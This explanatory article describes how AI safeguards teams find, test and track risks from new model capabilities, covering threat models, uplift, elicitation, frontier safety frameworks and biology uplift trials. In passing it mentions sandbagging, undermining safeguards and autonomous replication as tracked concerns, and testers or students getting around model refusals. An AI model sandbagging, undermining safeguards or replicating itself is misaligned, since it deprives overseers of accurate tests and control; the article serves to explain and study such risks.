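# How AI safeguards teams find and track risks from new model capabilities

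## How a new capability becomes a risk that safeguards teams test

An AI safeguards team at an AI company looks for ways the company's models could do harm, and builds and tests protections against that harm. The models are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. Companies train them on very large amounts of text and sell them as chat assistants, coding tools and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). Each generation can do things the last one could not. Most of the new abilities are useful, many can serve both good and bad purposes, and a few could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

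An emergent risk is one that appears or becomes serious because a model or product has gained a capability. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and monitoring what people do with it.

### How risks emerge

The clearest case is a new model that can do something earlier models could not. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether models could run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion through fake personas or fabricated content. With the safeguards removed, only the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks. This was the first time Anthropic had run the test,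 and it said both models would still need substantial human direction to run a real campaign.

A new tool can also create a risk while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of computer use, a tool that lets Claude operate a computer as a person would. Tests before launch showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Claude could already write the text, and the tool added a way to send it. Before launch, Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

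Users also find harmful uses that nobody at the company had listed. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that Google DeepMind therefore tries to foresee harms and also monitors real incidents. They add that people understand a technology's effects best after its release, when they have the least power to change it, a problem scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. To address this, Google DeepMind tests models at several points in their life, starting during training.

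### From threat model to monitoring

Suppose a company finds that its next model has become good at writing persuasive fraud messages. The safeguards team starts with a threat model, a written account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. It might describe a small criminal group that picks targets, collects personal details, writes to them, keeps up the conversation for weeks and finally moves the money. A model could help a lot with the writing and the conversation, but much less with moving the money. Based on this threat model, the team tests long exchanges with a wary target more than the spelling of a single email.

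The team next runs a capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do, usually with its refusals reduced or removed. Testers could have the model write to consenting volunteers and count how many it convinces. The team compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has already said stronger safeguards are needed. Setting the threshold before the test matters because a company with a finished model has a commercial reason to judge its abilities acceptable. However, developers reserve their formal thresholds for harms more serious than fraud. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists fraud among the misuse scenarios for its testers, under the Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude.

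If the model is good enough to worry about, the team chooses safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, sorts them into five types:

- Limiting the capability itself, for example by filtering the training data. This would work badly for fraud, since charities and advertisers want persuasive writing too.
- Training the model to refuse.
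- Detecting misuse, often with classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for signs of a particular harm, and then intervening.
- Controlling access, for instance by verifying a customer's identity before allowing bulk messages.
- Helping others to defend themselves, which in this case could mean passing scam patterns to banks.

Developers usually combine several of these because each one sometimes fails. They then run a safeguard test, in which testers try to misuse the protected product as a fraudster would, disguising what they want and trying again after each refusal. The Forum recommends testing the layers both separately and together. Separate tests show which layer is weak, and a combined test can expose a gap between two layers that each work well alone.

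The company then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, perhaps to a small group of customers first. After release, the team monitors live use. If investigators find criminals using the model for a step missing from the threat model, such as coaching the people who collect the money, the team revises the threat model and writes new tests.

### Why ability and protection need separate tests

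A capability evaluation measures what a model could help someone do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how well the safeguards prevent that help. A single test of the finished product cannot replace both, because a model that refuses every fraud request will look harmless even though it is still able to help with fraud. Anyone who gets around the refusals can use all of that ability.

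| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak ability** | Criminals gain little. The team can release the model, but should close the gap before a more able successor inherits it. | Criminals gain little. The strictness mostly costs honest users, such as a bank that wants sample scams for staff training. |
| **Strong ability** | Criminals gain a lot. The company should hold the release or restrict it until the protections improve. | Release may be acceptable, but safety now depends on the safeguards, so the team has to keep testing them. |

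Anthropic's influence-operation test falls in the bottom right. The models completed over half the tasks without safeguards and refused nearly every task with them. Readers who saw only the first result might conclude that any customer could run such a campaign, while those who saw only the second would not learn that the models had the ability. Anthropic did not give the number of tasks in its post, so readers cannot judge how strong the evidence is for the refusal rate.

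A case from the bottom left came to light in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. That total measures exposure and does not show how many people, if any, sought dangerous help. Even a perfect score in tests on the public product would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers were not running on the contractor platforms.

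Safeguard tests also need harmless requests. For its election tests, Anthropic paired 300 harmful prompts with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Neither of these two figures includes the monitoring that Anthropic adds once a model is in use. Simulated conversations are also more informative than single prompts for testing fraud safeguards, since a determined fraudster does not stop after one message.

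Even good test results leave much uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### Uplift and elicitation

A capable model adds little risk if people could do the same harm as easily without it. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, such as internet search. Suppose fraudsters with a search engine and old scam templates get replies from 10 targets in 100, and similar fraudsters who also have the model get 15. The uplift is 5 replies per 100, a 50% increase. Without the comparison group, a tester might credit the model with all 15. Real trials also have to show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

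The amount of uplift a model is found to give can depend on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from October 2026, defines uplift as the help a model gives beyond a person's existing knowledge. By that definition, a model that repeats the first page of search results gives a novice a lot of uplift, even though it adds almost nothing to what the novice could find by searching. The comparison with search is closer to what a safeguards team needs to know, because people could still use a search engine if the model were withheld.

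The other common source of error is elicitation, testers' efforts to get the best performance a model is capable of. They may reword the task, supply worked examples, connect tools, allow more attempts or remove trained refusals. If a model writes a convincing scam message in one attempt out of ten, testers who try once per target will record a success rate of 10%. A criminal who asks for ten drafts and can recognise a good one will have a convincing message about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the drafts are independent. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so the company may release it without the safeguards its real ability calls for.

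Outside testers can elicit only what their access to a model allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. Minimal access tells testers the model's standing instructions and what it can act on. Substantial access adds the configuration of its tools, including non-public configurations, and comprehensive access adds the design of the software that turns the model into an agent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give safeguard testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that any error is on the side of caution.

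### Who does the testing

In August 2025 Anthropic described its Safeguards team as specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the Usage Policy, advises the people who train Claude, tests models before release and enforces the rules afterwards. Its safety evaluations use clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations to check whether Claude follows the policy on subjects such as self-harm. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. The team assesses the risks of cyber harm and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons by writing threat models, measuring uplift with government and industry partners, and testing the safeguards. Its bias evaluations compare Claude's answers across political viewpoints and groups of people.

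When staff lack expertise in a subject, the team uses policy vulnerability testing, in which outside experts probe a model and compare its answers with the company's policies. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes the procedure. Staff and experts first agree on the policy area and the likely misuses. The experts then ask the model each question several times, starting with what an ordinary voter might ask and moving on to deliberate attempts at abuse. Staff and experts then review the results and decide what to fix. One round on election administration led to about ten fixes after it found that an earlier Claude model sometimes gave wrong or outdated voting information.

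Expert testing is slow, so Anthropic had a language model expand the experts' questions into larger automated tests that it could rerun after each fix. One test had over 700 questions on elections in the European Union. Staff checked a random sample of 64 and judged 89% relevant. Anthropic suggested that the size of the set makes up for the irrelevant questions, but a larger set only reduces random error, and adding questions will not help if the same share are irrelevant. Anthropic also credited extra training with a 10.4% improvement in how often the model referred people to authoritative sources. However, it compared Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which differ in many other ways, so the improvement may not be due to the training alone.

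Developers may also end up training a model towards the test. Google DeepMind guards against this with "assurance" evaluations, which use prompts the development team has never seen and inform the decision to release the model. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish these from the evaluations that developers run regularly to improve the model.

Several teams at Anthropic now do this work. By July 2026, Anthropic was crediting its Frontier Red Team and its Alignment Science Team with studying future risks such as automated AI research, while policy vulnerability testing stayed with Safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes another group that investigates real misuse, bans the accounts involved and works with Safeguards on better defences.

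Government institutes bring knowledge of national security to the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In October 2026 it was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister announced this after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI), is in a weaker position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, that it had no permanent leader,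 and that it had stopped publishing its research.

The centre still builds tests with contractors. Scale AI worked with it on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and kept the data private so that models could not learn the answers in training. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time and usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. A developer would have to act separately on the first finding, which concerns ability, and the second, which concerns safeguards.

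In the newest arrangement, outside testers work within the company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and safeguards as an "embedded evaluator". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says that Faculty's staff will have access comparable to an employee's and can observe models during training. Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, followed in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR's staff cannot see customer data or model architecture, among other things.

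How evaluators should be funded is contested. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work itself but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with AI developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but relies on developers for access to their models.

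## How developers choose which new dangers to track

Safeguards teams cannot test thoroughly for every harm a new model might cause, so developers decide in advance which dangers to test for at each major release. Many publish the decision in a frontier safety framework, a company policy on catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, found that most frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all track biological weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not. Google DeepMind tracks persuasion, which OpenAI dropped in 2025.

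### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI wrote its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 2 covers only severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

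1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model ends in harm of the size given above.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers.
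5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

The fourth criterion is a test of uplift against a fixed baseline, for which OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021. If testers compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model appearing to add a new danger.

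Three capabilities meet the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI measures these for each release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold.

OpenAI's five Research Categories are capabilities that fail at least one criterion for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in 2025 because much of the knowledge is classified, so it cannot study the danger fully on its own, and because a builder would still need fissile material and special equipment. Autonomous replication, in which a model survives and spreads without human help, is there because its threat model is immature. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long attack without direction. The last two are sandbagging, where a model behaves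 differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards. Both are included mainly because they could compromise the tests and protections for the Tracked Categories.

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests and to share summaries where it can, but it sets no High or Critical threshold. The category can still affect a release. If a model reaches High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI requires a separate report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, because of the possible link with long-range autonomy, which is a Research Category.

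OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each Tracked Category. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

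OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind these thresholds. It also advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite because, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in many cases dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, where the link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, but that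 policy explains how the company meets its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before launch, meaning a detailed, evidence-based argument that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Google DeepMind also requires this review before large-scale internal use, because such a model could do harm without being released to customers.

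The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, narrowed the definitions of its critical capability levels to the threats that need the strictest handling. If these were the only levels, a model that could help with moderately damaging cyberattacks but not the worst ones would formally count only as not having reached the critical level. The framework would then give no reason to look further until a successor reached it. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to spot and assess less extreme risks sooner.

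OpenAI had made the opposite decision a year earlier. Version 2 of its framework removed the 2023 version's Low and Medium levels because they did not affect how staff did the work. The two decisions are compatible. A lower level helps if reaching it leads someone to run more tests or prepare a safeguard, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a level with no action attached will fall out of use.

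### Anthropic's thresholds since February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and changed what a threshold commits the company to. The July 2026 edition pairs each threshold with two responses. One is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The other is a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. The recommendations now call for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low instead of listing specific controls, because Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid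 for capabilities that do not exist yet.

Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, a third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them, and the fourth covers automated research and development. The policy leaves the choice of further dangers to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must explain Anthropic's criteria for choosing threat models. OpenAI's five criteria are easier for an outsider to check because they stay the same from one report to the next.

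Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It says it remains free to pause in other situations too.

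Stelling and colleagues warn that when developers measure risk against their competitors, as several companies do, standards can fall together, with each company citing the others as justification. OpenAI's framework has a similar but stricter exception, which lets the company relax a safeguard if it can confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

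### CB-1, CB-2 and the change in May 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for the two weapons thresholds. CB-1 concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of one system card, describes the central question as whether the model helps non-experts produce known weapons. Some Claude models have since reached or probably reached this level.

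CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of rare experts the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic roughly defines the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the experts as perhaps a few hundred people worldwide. It compares this team with one limited to the best AI models of 2023.

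Anthropic's split resembles OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology. High also covers novices and known threats, and Critical covers experts and new threats. Under OpenAI's wording, a model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a new threat, while Anthropic's second level requires the model to be able to take the expert's place.

Anthropic's new approach makes the most difference at CB-2. At CB-1, the company expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, using classifiers, access controls, continual attempts to break the safeguards, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). At CB-2, it recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. The company itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more uses and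 to advise policymakers on detecting the threat, but it does not say it expects to meet the stricter standard.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses a new definition of CB-2, which the company introduced in version 3.3 of the policy on 26 May. The previous wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms. Anthropic says in its version history that the revision makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic regards it as a clarification, not a change of substance.

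That is hard to accept from the wording alone. A model might let an expert team finish a three-year project in one year, although the team still needs its leading specialist. That model could well meet a threshold about help, but it would not meet the new one because it has not replaced the specialist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writing that the new version looks only at replacing scarce expertise and excludes other ways a model could contribute. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

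Anthropic's tests may be broader than its definition. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, says the company tests whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. If so, the one-year project would show up in the results even if it did not cross the threshold.

The revision also took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. This timing makes it hard for outsiders to confirm that Anthropic settled the threshold before it knew the results, though it does not show that Opus 4.8 would have crossed the old threshold.

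The threshold for automated research has also changed. A model reaches it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July. In July it excluded a case the earlier text had left open, in which AI tools speed up research a lot but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture research that keeps accelerating itself. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

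Some changes of this kind are reasonable, since developers write thresholds for abilities nobody has seen yet. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a checkpoint for more testing, because it had concluded that the level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI moved the same danger to its Research Categories. These similar judgements are some evidence that the original thresholds were premature, though both companies also had an interest in fewer restrictions.

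### Persuasion: one danger, two decisions

OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion as one of its dangers. The Critical level, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. When OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria for severe harms. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and laws that help people trace the origin of online content.

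OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about OpenAI's excluded categories in general. The criteria can still be applied to an example, such as a government using a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters in another country in the weeks before an election.

Election interference is a **plausible** risk. A model could learn what worries each voter, argue with them over several weeks, and persuade enough of them to switch sides or stay at home. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists election interference as a risk.

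It is doubtful that a model's influence on elections meets the **measurable** criterion. Testers can check whether a conversation changes a volunteer's mind, and Anthropic's influence-operation test measures how much of a campaign a model can run. But they can't tell from either result how many votes would change, because real voters also listen to their friends, the news and the other side.

Severity is probably the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet, and OpenAI's reference to severe harm suggests that it thought so too. Changing an election result does not in itself kill thousands of people or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars. It could lead to a war or an economic collapse, but that adds several uncertain steps to the threat model.

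Persuasion probably meets the "net new" criterion. Governments already pay people to run influence operations, but the criterion also covers scale and cost, and no government could afford enough staff to argue individually with millions of voters for weeks.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Opinions change slowly, which gives journalists, platforms and opponents time to respond, but an election result is very hard to reverse once the winner has taken office. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this criterion is met.

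OpenAI can therefore defend leaving persuasion out of the Tracked Categories. Its reasons for not making persuasion a Research Category are less clear, since that list exists for capabilities that fail some of the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own model o3, when it assessed the company's argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least to that list. A language model's assessment is weak evidence, but his main point does not depend on it. He argues that a problem that needs a response from society can also need one from the developer. Version 2 still covers part of the danger, because OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people where an attack requires it.

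Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. Flynn and colleagues describe this as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations over the course of conversations with a model. To meet the level, misuse of this ability must also be reasonably expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind based the level on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and said it would keep working on ways to measure the risk.

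OpenAI and Google DeepMind both require that the harm be severe, but they apply this requirement at different points. OpenAI uses it to decide whether to list persuasion as a danger. Google DeepMind already lists manipulation and uses severity to decide whether a particular model has reached the level it set. This commits Google DeepMind to keep checking, even if no current model comes close. Its staff therefore have to spend time on a danger that may never become severe, using tests that are still immature.

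OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into its written policies because of the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. METR (2025) uses the same four in a sample framework based on the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a far lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, one that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

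Even so, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three. It defines capability tiers for those three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is a fair point about influence operations, which often show up as a pattern across many accounts that a test of a single conversation would not reveal. But monitoring begins only once people have the model. A test before release could show the monitoring team that a new model can run far more of a campaign than the last one, as Anthropic's test did for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

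### An outside rating of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned those industries' practices into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, then scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher initially scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

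| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Best practice of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 26% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 21% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 38% | 41% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 35% | 49% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **33%** | **34%** | **20%** | **18%** | **54%** |

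The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion. That score, 54%, is three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by using practices that already exist. Anthropic's narrow lead comes mostly from governance, where it was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail. OpenAI came first on identifying risks, the group of criteria that matters most for choosing what to track.

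None of the twelve companies had committed to a process for finding kinds of danger that were not already on its list, and all scored between 0% and 10% on this measure. This is the most serious gap for emergent risks. A company can therefore test carefully for biological weapons and cyberattacks but have no formal way to notice a different kind of danger. Companies also rarely explained why they left a danger out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10% for explaining these omissions.

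Another criticism is that nobody outside the companies validates their threat models. Outsiders can check a threat model only if the company publishes it in enough detail. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI set out concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and may ask independent experts for an opinion, but does not have to.

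The scores need some caution because the researchers read only the frameworks. A company would score badly if it documented few of its good practices, and well if it made good promises and broke them. The researchers also gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but well behind it in other ratings that count research and model reports.

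The companies' best defence, which the study itself offers, is that AI risk management is young, while aviation had decades to develop its practices. Companies also have a legal reason to keep their wording vague. California can fine a large developer up to a million dollars each time it violates its own framework, so a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. The same law may also make companies keep the promises they write down.

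The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3 addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic now says it will work towards public reviews of its Risk Reports by outsiders who have no financial interest in the company, see almost everything in the report and may publish their disagreements. For now, it must commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and notes that no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist.

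An early example suggests that such reviews can change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. It advised readers to rely on the original review, which assessed the text as Anthropic first submitted it. Outside reviewers have had less evidence about CB-2. MCNAIR had only public evidence for judging Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and it pointed out that this conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations.

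## Trials of whether AI helps novices do biological work

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High level for biology both depend on how much a model helps people with basic training. Testing the model alone cannot measure this, because even when a model can give the right answer, a novice may fail to ask for it, recognise it or carry it out. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might differ from the rest in other ways that affect the results, such as skill or motivation.

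### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people could use only the internet and 25 could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

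A virologist at the contractor Gryphon Scientific marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert checked the marks. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. People with GPT-4 were no faster and scored no higher on innovation.

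The students gained less from GPT-4 than the experts did, but this may reflect the model's safeguards as much as the students' lack of training. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good part of their time trying to get around the refusals.

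OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", because none of the differences was statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. With ten independent comparisons (five tasks in two sets of people) and no real effect, the probability of this is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI corrected for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for each of ten comparisons would be 0.5%.

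Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong correction for the study. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many results without knowing what they are looking for. OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and he argued that a single test of overall accuracy needs no correction. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this test would have been statistically significant.

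Marcus's argument is the stronger one here, and he recommends a larger follow-up with a single test registered in advance. His other evidence is weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and he reads this as a possible fourfold increase in success. But if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five people would still end up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which is as unlikely as five coin tosses all landing heads, or 1 in 32. However, the same people did all five tasks. If a few of the strongest biologists were assigned by chance to the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task.

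OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It says standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger can be much worse than raising a false alarm.

The study also measured only what people could write down. OpenAI found that instructions for dangerous biological work could already be found with a quick search, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It suggested that laboratory access and practical expertise are more likely to hold people back. To test whether AI helps with the practical part, researchers needed to put novices in a laboratory.

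### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

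The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, and the researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment.

Participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and did not connect to one another, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and staff gave them no technical help. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

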